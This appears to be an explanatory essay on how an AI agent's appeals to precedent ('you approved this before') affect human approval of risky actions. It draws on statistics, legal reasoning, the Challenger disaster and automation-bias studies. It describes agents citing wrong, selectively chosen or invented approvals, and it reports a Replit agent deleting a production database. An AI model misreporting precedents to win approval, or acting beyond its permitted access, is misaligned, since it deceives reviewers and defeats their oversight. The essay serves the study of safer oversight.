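# How AI agents' appeals to precedent affect human approval of their actions

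## Approval requests and the reasons agents give

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as reading files, running commands, sending messages or changing records. It chooses each step based on the results of earlier ones. Many agents stop before a risky step and send an approval request to a person, the reviewer, who approves or rejects the action. Agents often give reasons with their requests, and some of those reasons appeal to precedent, such as an earlier approval ("you approved this last month"), past success ("this worked the last forty times") or a similar case elsewhere. It is an open question whether such appeals lead reviewers to approve actions they would otherwise reject.

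### How a request reaches the reviewer

A language model only writes text, so an agent needs a program around the model to carry out its actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) calls this program the harness. It sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, carries out the actions in it, returns the results and repeats until the work is done. Joshi treats the model's reply as a request, never as a decision. Before a command runs, part of the harness checks whether it can run without the person's approval. If it can't, the harness pauses and sends the person an approval request.

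Companies differ on which actions need approval. By default, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can edit files inside the project folder but has to ask before it edits files elsewhere or uses the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, any connected tool advertised as destructive needs approval every time. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of the 21 production systems they examined in April 2026 used approval while the agent was running. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a human, and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. These recorded decisions can then serve as precedents for later requests.

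Approval prompts vary widely in how much they show the reviewer. Wang and colleagues found prompts that ask whether to allow an action but give no context. The most detailed prompts show a changed file line by line or summarize a whole plan. Most prompts in daily use show a raw command on a single line. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including a plain-language summary, a signal of how hard the action is to undo, buttons to approve, reject or modify it, and a panel that explains the agent's reason for it.

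That panel holds the rationale, the reasons an agent gives for an action it proposes. The harness can display the exact command it is about to run and its arguments (the file names, addresses or amounts that go with it), but the rationale is text from the model, and nothing guarantees that it is true. Joshi's rule is that an approval request should begin with the harness's own reason for asking.

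Suppose an agent that maintains a company's database proposes to delete twelve tables whose names end in "old". The action is the deletion, and its arguments are the database's address and the twelve table names. The harness requires a review before any deletion, so it pauses. Below the command, the agent has added the rationale that reviewers approved the same clean-up in March and June and no fault followed. The reviewer can read the table names but may not know what still depends on those tables, and could decide based on the rationale instead of finding out.

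Reviewers are wary of deletion requests and want reasons for them. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 69.2% said they were less likely to allow an agent to delete files than to grant other requests, and 67.3% said the same of requests that did not fit the task. One interviewee usually asks of a deletion request, "why do you want to delete this?" An agent can answer that question by citing a precedent. Reviewers' caution has some basis. In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database, which Wang and colleagues attributed to settings that let it write to live data during development work.

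### What counts as a precedent, and how one can mislead

An agent that appeals to precedent cites a past decision, a past outcome, or an outside case it says is similar. The database agent cited both a past decision and a past outcome, which are worth separating because confirming each requires different records.

An agent can support a request by citing an earlier decision, the outcome of an earlier action, or an outside case or source. If it says "Reviewers approved this in March," an approval log can confirm that someone with the authority to decide did so. If it says "No fault followed," the reviewer can check error reports and requests to restore lost data, but these records are only as reliable as the chance that somebody would have noticed a loss. If it cites a vendor's manual that recommends dropping unused tables after ninety days, or another team that did the same thing, the reviewer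 has to find the source, confirm that it contains what the agent attributes to it, and judge whether the two settings are alike. Checking probably takes more time and effort the farther the record is from the reviewer's own systems.

All of these claims assume that the proposed action is the same as the earlier one, and it might not be. The March clean-up may have changed a test copy, or one of the twelve tables may since have become the source for a billing report.

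In one mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a second model reviews actions in place of a human. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of a rationale that might lead this model to a wrong decision: "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Partly for that reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from what the reviewer sees. Even so, in most of the missed dangerous actions that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but found something that looked like approval and did not check what the approval covered. Sometimes the user had approved a similar action earlier, but, as Anthropic puts it, "one approval isn't a pattern". OpenAI's *Auto-review* sets a narrow rule for the equivalent feature in Codex. A user who overrides a refusal approves one retry of that exact action, and the approval does not carry over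 to similar actions later.

An agent can cite a misleading precedent by honest mistake. In the invented example, the database agent finds two real approvals in its history but doesn't notice that they were for a test system. Anthropic includes this kind of error among the four causes of dangerous actions it identifies, and gives a similar example in which an agent assumes a resource is for testing when other people share it.

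Selective citation is harder to spot because every sentence in the rationale may be true. An agent might cite approvals from March and June but leave out a reviewer's refusal in September, or the time an engineer had to restore a table from backup. Precedents picked this way are weak evidence even when each one is real. The omission can happen automatically. When a conversation outgrows what the model can take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, a step Joshi calls compaction. If the summary keeps the approvals but drops the refusal, the agent will have only the approvals to cite.

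In a fabrication, the March approval never happened. Language models can produce fluent text about an approval whether or not a record of it exists, so a made-up approval reads just like a real one. Anthropic acknowledges a related limitation in its model reviewer. If the user never named a particular job, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent got the job's identifier from a query or invented it.

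An agent can cite the wrong approval, leave out part of the record, or invent an approval without intending to deceive anyone. These errors look the same to a reviewer who sees only the text of the request, but each takes a different check to detect. To catch a wrong citation, the reviewer compares the earlier action with the new one. Detecting an omission requires looking at the whole record, including refusals, and detecting a fabrication requires checking whether the cited approval exists.

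### Following the agent, and being wrong to

Reviewers who do not check an agent's request may show automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. They may also show overreliance, which means accepting an AI recommendation that is wrong.

Automation bias and overreliance often occur together, but they are distinct. A reviewer who approves the deletion because the agent seems competent shows automation bias, even if the tables turn out to be useless and nothing is lost. A reviewer who studies the March approval in the log, wrongly concludes that it matches the new request and approves a harmful deletion has overrelied on the agent despite looking for evidence. A high approval rate does not establish either one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission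 prompts, but most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

### Isolating the effect of a rationale

The causal question is narrower than whether reviewers approve too much. Take a set of actions that a reviewer ought to reject. Show them to some reviewers with a precedent-based rationale and to others without one, assign the reviewers at random, and keep everything else on the screen the same. The unsafe approval rate is the share of these actions that reviewers approve. The effect of the rationale is

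unsafe approval rate with the rationale − unsafe approval rate without it.

The action has to stay fixed because agents will tend to cite precedents for routine actions, which are the ones that have them. A company that simply compared requests in its logs would be comparing different actions as well as different rationales. A similar problem arose in a recent experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Some participants approved or rejected an agent's actions one at a time, while others first wrote rules that settled some actions in advance and sent the rest to a prompt. At the prompts, the first group approved 40.3% of the actions that overstepped the agent's task, and the rule-writers approved 66.8%. The paper draws no causal conclusion from this gap because the rule-writers saw prompts only for actions their own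 rules had marked "ask", so the two groups were not judging the same mix of actions.

A good experiment on precedent would also need a third group, whose requests gave some other reason of about the same length ("these tables take up space"). Otherwise, an apparent effect of precedent could come from giving any reason at all. As of late 2026, even the simpler experiment, which would show human reviewers the same agent action with and without a precedent, does not appear to have been published. The existing evidence covers the separate steps: what a past approval is worth, whether reviewers read requests, how explanations and earlier cases influence people, and whether anyone looks up what an agent cites.

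### Why one rate is not enough

If the experiment were run and the unsafe approval rate rose, that would be bad news, but it wouldn't show the whole effect of citing precedents. Some precedents are true and relevant, and learning of them should lead reviewers to approve more of the acceptable requests. The unsafe approval rate is also incomplete as a measure of safeguards. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out that an approval screen can lower this rate simply by making reviewers reject everything, so they pair it with the legitimate approval rate, the share of acceptable actions that reviewers approve.

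With both rates in hand one can separate two things that a single rate runs together: how well the reviewer tells acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, which is discrimination, and how readily the reviewer approves anything. The standard tool is signal detection theory. Imagine that each request leaves the reviewer with an impression of how acceptable it is. Good requests leave better impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reviewer approves whatever falls above some threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations:

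d' = z(legitimate approval rate) − z(unsafe approval rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A reviewer who cannot tell good from bad approves both at the same rate and has a d' of 0. The criterion c measures the threshold and equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. In the convention of *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a negative c indicates a tendency to accept advice whatever its quality.

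Here is an invented example. A reviewer handles 100 requests, 90 good and 10 bad, first without rationales and then with them.

| | Without rationales | With rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Good requests approved (of 90) | 80 | 88 |
| Bad requests approved (of 10) | 4 | 7 |
| Legitimate approval rate | 88.9% (z = 1.22) | 97.8% (z = 2.01) |
| Unsafe approval rate | 40% (z = −0.25) | 70% (z = 0.52) |
| Discrimination, d' | 1.47 | 1.49 |
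| Criterion, c | −0.48 | −1.27 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 86 | 91 |

Discrimination has hardly moved. The threshold has dropped a long way. The reviewer has become more lenient, not more discerning.

The last row shows correct decisions rising from 86 to 91 with rationales, even though the reviewer approves seven bad actions instead of four. Anyone who scored the reviewer only on accuracy would therefore report that rationales help. Good requests are so common here that a reviewer who approved every request unread would get 90 right, more than the careful reviewer who saw no rationales. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy and agreement with the AI, the usual measures in this field, don't show whether a design has changed how much evidence people require.

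Leniency is sometimes justified. *Beyond AI advice* shows that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, but the benefit also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the example, rationales lead to eight more good approvals and three more bad ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrongful approval does less than about 2.7 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That might be true for a spelling correction. For the database, a wrongful refusal leaves some useless tables on a disk for another week, while a wrongful approval may destroy live records. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly describes overreliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as the opposite fault.

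The simple formula assumes that impressions of good and bad requests are equally spread out, the "equal variance" model that *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses for people working with automated aids. The formula also fails when a reviewer approves all or none of a group, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds one half to each count of approvals and one to each total, which here gives 1.43 and 1.45 and does not change the conclusion. The small sample is a more serious problem. With only ten bad requests, a rise from four approvals to seven could easily be luck, and a real study would need many more requests.

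More detailed approval screens can help people tell unsafe requests from legitimate ones. Hossain and colleagues had 20 people judge requests through a conventional prompt with a short description of the action, and another 20 through a screen that added the action's exact arguments, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier events. The first group approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests and 91.7% of the legitimate ones; the second was somewhat stricter, approving 32.5% and 87.5%. The second group was also better at telling the requests apart, with a d' of about 1.60 compared with 1.26 for the first, calculated from those pooled rates.

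## What a past success or approval proves

An agent that reports forty earlier clean-ups without a fault gives its reviewer real evidence, because if deleting unused tables were very dangerous, forty deletions would probably have caused trouble by now. People can make mistakes by ignoring a track record as well as by trusting one. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the commission report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes a safety officer who estimated the reliability of solid-fuel rockets by counting past flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. NASA officials preferred "engineering judgment" to the count. Management put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

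Past decisions deserve some weight too, for different reasons. A reviewer who approves a clean-up in March and refuses an identical one in June has probably made a mistake one of those times, and the people who depend on the agent can't plan around either answer. Following earlier decisions also saves work and lets newcomers use an experienced colleague's judgement. Sometimes a past approval settles the matter because the question is what someone wants. If an agent asks which folder should hold old invoices, the manager's earlier answer is the best evidence. But an earlier approval doesn't make a table safe to delete if a billing report still depends on it.

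### How much forty clean runs show

Suppose an action fails with the same unknown probability p each time, and that one run has no influence on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that fits the record reasonably well, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in more than 30 operations, but shorter records need the exact formula.

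| Runs without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

Forty clean runs are therefore consistent with a failure rate of about one in fourteen. Whether that is tolerable depends on what a failure costs. If letting the agent delete the tables saves $50 of somebody's time and a bad deletion costs $20,000 to repair, approval saves money on average only when the failure rate is below 50/20,000, or 0.25%. The agent would need about 1,200 clean runs to bring the upper bound on its failure rate that low.

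That bound is pessimistic, though, and a reviewer who treats it as the best estimate will refuse too many actions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later decision calculations, and recommends a candid estimate that uses everything known about the case. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. For a five-step task with forty clean runs behind each step, combining the bounds gives a failure rate of up to 31%, although it is very unlikely that all five steps have failure rates at their upper limits.

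A reviewer's estimate should start from what they believed before hearing about the forty runs. A reviewer who thought every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should now expect a failure rate of 1/(n + 2), or 2.4%. At $20,000 a failure, that is an expected loss of $476 to save $50, so this reviewer should still refuse. Another reviewer may know from about a thousand comparable deletions that one in a thousand goes wrong. Forty more successes lower this reviewer's estimate from 0.1% to 0.096%. The expected loss is about $19, so this reviewer should approve, as they should have without the agent's forty runs. The streak changes neither decision, but it would change the first reviewer's if a failure cost only $1,000, because the break-even rate would then be 5%.

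All of these figures assume that the runs were independent and equally risky, conditions that O'Reilly's *Case Summary* of the rule states. An agent's runs can easily fail to meet them. For example, forty runs of one script against the same test database in one afternoon are closer to a single trial than to forty. The figures also assume that someone would have noticed any failure. If half of all bad deletions go undetected, forty apparently clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 14%, twice the figure in the table.

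### Successes chosen from a longer record

Suppose the agent writes "three similar runs succeeded". Even if all three runs happened, what they prove depends on how the agent chose them.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a past success or approval supports the claim that an action is safe. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the action is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the action is dangerous. A reviewer can multiply their earlier odds that the action is safe by this ratio to get the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

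Take a safe kind of action that fails 1% of the time and a dangerous kind that fails 30% of the time. If somebody draws three past runs at random and all three succeeded, the ratio is

0.99³ / 0.70³ = 0.970 / 0.343 ≈ 2.8

A reviewer who began with even odds should now think it 74% likely that the action is the safe kind. That is modest but useful evidence. If the agent instead searched a record of sixty runs for three successes, it would almost certainly have found them whether or not the action was the safe kind. The ratio is then 1, so the reviewer should stay at even odds. Even an action that fails nine times in ten would produce at least three successes in sixty runs about 95% of the time.

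A citation of this kind can even count against the action. An agent might always report a spotless record when it has one. A safe action has a spotless record over sixty runs about 55% of the time, so the agent cites "three similar runs succeeded" instead in only about 45% of safe cases, but in nearly every dangerous case. The likelihood ratio in favor of safety is about 0.45, so the reviewer should trust the action less after reading the rationale. This inference holds only if the agent can see its whole record and reports it consistently, and a reviewer will rarely be sure of either.

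The same three runs are informative again if the agent has to select them by a rule fixed in advance. An agent that must always report its last three runs, good or bad, cannot pick them for their results, so the ratio goes back to 2.8 if those runs are typical of the rest.

People pick cases this way too. Feynman's example was the certification of the shuttle's main engines. Engineers had found cracks in turbine blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and the program set its limit at that same figure. Three other turbines had run at least 3,800 seconds, and two of them had 17 cracked blades between them. When asked what had become of the old safety factor of two, the program's defenders pointed to the third, which had run 3,800 seconds without a crack. The limit looked cautious because it was less than half that time.

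### Which past cases are similar enough

Both calculations treat the earlier runs as trials of the action now proposed. But more than one choice of which past cases to count is usually defensible, a difficulty philosophers and statisticians call the reference class problem. Feynman's rocket figures show how much this choice can change the estimate. The failure rate was 1 in 25 for all solid-fuel rockets, but Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature designs, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care in choosing and inspecting parts. NASA officials wanted crewed flight treated as a separate class, in which they said the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

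Narrowing the class of past cases makes them more alike but leaves fewer of them. Of the database agent's forty clean-ups, 36 may have been on test copies and four on live data. If the new request concerns live data, the four are the closer match, and four runs without a failure allow a failure rate of up to 53%. A reviewer can use all forty only by assuming that test and live databases carry about the same risk, which is the point in doubt. Statistics can't settle which differences matter, so the reviewer needs to know how the action could go wrong.

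Lawyers face the same problem whenever they argue from an earlier case, and researchers in AI and law have tried to state their method exactly. HYPO, a program for arguing trade-secret disputes, describes each case as a set of factors, as the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021) explains. A factor is a typical pattern of facts that favours one side. HYPO's successor, CATO, has thirteen factors for each side, according to *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (2021). *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) notes that two of them are easy to confuse. One applies if somebody could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, and the other applies if the defendant actually did so.

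Arguments in HYPO have three steps. One side cites a precedent that shares factors with the new case. The other side distinguishes the precedent by pointing to factors the two cases do not share, or cites a counterexample that went the other way. The first side then replies, perhaps by playing down a difference, which in CATO can mean naming another factor that makes up for a missing one. A rationale in an approval request normally contains only the first step. The reviewer has to supply the second and also check that the cited case exists. Some lawyers who relied on chatbots failed to make that check.

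The philosopher John Horty worked out when a precedent settles a new case and when it leaves the decision open. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out his two models. In the result model, an earlier approval requires a new one if

- every factor that favoured approval then is present again now, and
- every factor against approval now was already present then.

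The new request is then at least as strong as the old one. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori. Suppose that in March three factors favoured the clean-up: nobody had used the tables for ninety days, a backup existed, and the database was a test copy. The one factor against it was that the command can't be undone. In the new request, the tables have also gone unused for ninety days and a backup exists, but the data is live and a year-end report reads one of the tables. The new request therefore fails both conditions. The March approval doesn't show that the new request is wrong, but it doesn't require anyone to approve it.

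Under Horty's reason model, what a precedent establishes also depends on the earlier decision-maker's reason. If the March reviewer wrote "approved because there is a backup", the precedent establishes that a backup outweighs the lack of an undo. It would then cover deleting a live database with a backup, provided nothing new counted against the deletion. The year-end report is new, so the precedent would not settle the present request. When the log holds only a click on "approve", nobody can tell which factor was decisive, and the reviewer has to use the result model, which treats all the favourable factors as necessary. An approval without a recorded reason is therefore a precedent for fewer later requests.

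Precedents can also conflict. In an example in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025), one earlier case requires a decision for the plaintiff and another for the defendant. The model resolves such conflicts using the dates of the decisions and the ranks of the courts. A company could likewise use date and rank if a junior engineer approved an action in March and the database owner refused it in September. But a reviewer who hears only about the March approval won't know there is a conflict.

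These models compare cases only by the factors that somebody has thought to list. This matters for agents because, if nobody knows that temperature or a year-end report makes a difference, two cases can match on every listed factor and still differ in the one that causes the failure.

### What an earlier approval adds

A past success gives at least some information about the world, whereas a past approval shows that somebody said yes. The approval's value as evidence depends on how often that person says yes to bad requests. Its likelihood ratio is the rate at which the person approves legitimate actions divided by the rate at which they approve unsafe ones. If they approve everything, the ratio is exactly 1, which makes the approval no evidence at all. The approval rates that Hossain and colleagues measured give a ratio of about 1.7 for people who saw only a short description of each action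 and 2.7 for those who saw fuller information. In both cases, an approval is at most about as strong as the evidence from three randomly chosen successes in the earlier example.

Several approvals are stronger evidence than one only if the reviewers judged separately. Two independent approvals at 1.7 each combine to about 2.8. If the June reviewer approved because the March reviewer had, the June approval adds almost no evidence. The agent can still truthfully report two approvals, and the count can keep growing without anyone checking the tables again.

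### The Challenger launch

NASA's decision to launch Challenger combined nearly all of these errors, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident documented them in unusual detail. The shuttle's two solid rocket boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. The commission reported in *An Accident Rooted in History* that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded one ring to a depth of 0.053 inches.

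The shuttle returned safely, as it did after later flights with similar damage. By March 1984 the two organisations had a standard argument for continuing to fly. Their analysis put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still held in a laboratory test. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, though the backup ring held. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then imposed a formal constraint on further launches, but waived it for six flights in a row.

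Feynman objected to counting a flight with a damaged seal as a clean success. He compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the second. Officials had noted that one ring had eroded only a third of the way to the depth at which it would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. The design has failed even though the bridge is still standing, because the beam was never meant to crack. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," he wrote. Nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, so nobody could say that it would stop at a third next time.

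What a record proves therefore depends on what counts as a failure. NASA had 24 successes in 24 flights if only a lost shuttle counts as a failure, but at least seven failures if heat damage to the seals also counts. Feynman saw the same shift with the turbine blades. US aviation regulators treated a crack as a failure, but the shuttle program came to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Similarly, a database agent that reports "no fault followed" may be leaving out a time when an engineer restored a table before anyone complained.

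The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. According to testimony the Commission published in *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, someone on the conference call that followed objected that a flight at 75°F had also had soot behind a seal, so temperature could not be the explanation. The engineer Roger Boisjoly answered that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse, but he had no figures to prove that cold was the cause.

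Figures did exist, but the managers had looked only at flights with damaged seals, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones by chance less than once in 200 tries. The Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, which makes the pattern look somewhat stronger than it is. The managers had made a selection error like the one in the three-successes example, though apparently without any wish to hide the undamaged flights.

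Even the complete record could not have shown that the launch was safe. The forecast temperature was far outside NASA's experience, and the joints were at about 31°F at lift-off. *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) describes the step from 23 earlier flights at 53–81°F to one at 31°F as an "enormous extrapolation". In Horty's terms, the cold was a serious factor against launching that no precedent contained.

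A 1982 NASA document also justified the shuttle's joint partly by its likeness to the one on the Air Force's very reliable Titan III. But the Titan's insulation fitted tightly enough to keep most of the gas away from its O-ring, while the shuttle's O-rings had to take the main pressure behind a layer of putty. The shuttle's joint also bent more. George Morefield, an engineer who knew the Titan's history, told Mulloy in 1984 that it had flown more than a thousand of these joints without a failure. He still thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail. By the rule of three, a thousand joints without a failure imply a failure rate below about 0.3% for the Titan's joint, but they are very weak evidence about a joint that worked differently.

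Meanwhile, earlier approvals had begun to replace analysis. The NASA official who signed a 1983 waiver for the joint told the Commission he signed it because of a committee's 1980 review. In February 1985, after the coldest flight so far, Thiokol warned in an 18-page analysis that low temperature made leaks past the seal more likely. The analysis had been reduced to a single chart by the time it reached NASA's top-level review. The chart listed the risk as acceptable, cited the readiness review for a flight the year before, and left out temperature.

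On the conference call, this history of twenty-four safe returns made launching look like the normal choice, so the people who objected had to prove that it was unsafe. Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, first recommended against launching and then changed his position. He later testified that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to show that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he said.

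Those returns proved much less than the managers supposed. Twenty-four flights without a loss are consistent with a risk as high as about 12% per flight, thousands of times management's figure. A later NASA study, reported by collectSPACE in 2011, estimated the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. At those odds, NASA had about a 7% chance of getting through 24 flights without a disaster. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them.

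The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of how competent people at NASA came to accept damage to the space shuttle before the Challenger disaster. She first suspected misconduct, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), but found in the archives that engineers and managers had followed NASA's own procedures. They found damage, tried a fix, saw the shuttle return and came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* calls this the normalization of deviance and describes the launch as a disastrous mistake. According to Publishers Weekly's 1996 review, she argued that small, seemingly harmless changes to standards led to disaster even though nobody broke a specific rule.

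The Commission had judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan did. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, it concluded that they knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. Some of the Commission's evidence conflicts with Vaughan's account, because it shows that not everyone came to see the damage as normal. A 1979 Marshall memo called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable", and in July 1985 Boisjoly warned his superiors in writing that a failure could kill the crew. In Columbia Magazine's retelling of Vaughan's account, the engineers had too little data to persuade NASA, whereas the Commission found that a careful analysis of past flights would have revealed the link between the damage and cold.

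Vaughan's explanation fits the managers better than the engineers who objected, and it doesn't excuse the missing comparison. But it does explain why the pattern recurred, which misconduct alone would not. In 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. Vaughan worked with the board that investigated, and its findings were similar to those on Challenger.

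## Whether reviewers read what they approve

Unlike NASA's managers, who heard the engineers' warning and argued with it, a person who reviews an AI agent's requests may approve them without reading them. The agent's rationale then makes no difference. Suppose the database agent's reviewer habitually clicks "approve" a second after the prompt appears. The deletion would go ahead whether or not the agent cited the approvals from March and June. Inattention is therefore a rival explanation for any bad approval that follows an appeal to precedent. It also needs a different remedy, because a more honest rationale doesn't help if the reviewer doesn't read it.

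### Silent failures and wrong instructions

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before AI agents existed. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the classic experiment, a simulated flight task, in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, gives the full design. Eighty students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had a computerised aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

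Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call these misses errors of omission, and they call following a wrong instruction an error of commission. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one, and only one student followed none of them.

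A reviewer who approves a harmful deletion on the agent's recommendation makes an error of commission. Overlooking the year-end report because the agent didn't mention it would be an error of omission.

Students still did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They also underestimated its reliability. Its announcements and instructions were each about 94% reliable, but the students put the figure at about 82%. They kept following the aid even though they believed it was wrong almost one time in five. Those who rated it lowest made fewer errors, so distrust helped somewhat, but doubt didn't lead most students to check the gauges.

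These results don't show whether the students never looked at the gauges, or looked and believed the computer anyway. To find out, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a flight computer reports a fire in one engine and the gauges show that the other is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and was told each time how reliable the two sources were. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had probably failed to check the gauges. If approvals work the same way, a reviewer who saw the September refusal beside the March approval would take both into account. But Skitka gave the students both readings and the reliability of each, whereas approval prompts rarely include conflicting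 evidence or its reliability.

Doctors sometimes read the evidence correctly and still defer to an AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation in which radiology residents classified breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes with a wrong risk estimate from an AI. They classified some images correctly despite a wrong estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. Inattention can't explain those errors, because the residents had read the images correctly.

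### Training and experience

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the standard review of this research. It concluded that automation bias occurs in both experts and novices, and in teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. It also concluded that practice alone does not prevent complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated system when other tasks compete for a person's attention. The review gave attention a central role in both problems.

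Skitka's second flight experiment suggests that training can help a little. It involved 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Some received ordinary instructions, some were told that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Students with ordinary instructions followed 3.84 of the six wrong instructions from the aid, while those who had learned about the errors followed 2.59, or 43%. The training did not reduce errors of omission. Telling students that they must verify had no reliable effect, nor did adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" beside every instruction on the screen. Adding "please review carefully" to a company's approval prompts therefore probably won't help much.

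Medical studies differ on how much experience protects people from an AI's mistakes. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller study, in which nine readers assessed brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the scans on which the AI raised false alarms as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% with it. The most experienced readers gave that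 rating 63.3% of the time in both conditions.

General education about AI may not protect people either. NEJM Clinician summarises a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Physicians whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those who received error-free suggestions. The trial did not compare trained physicians with untrained ones, so the course may have reduced the harm from the errors, but it clearly did not prevent it.

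### One dangerous command among many safe ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published the most direct test so far of whether people read an agent's approval requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in Claude Code. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so nothing harmful could run.

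Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, and the rest approved it. The sampling error is about two percentage points either way. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so most were recognisable as dangerous from the information it received. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

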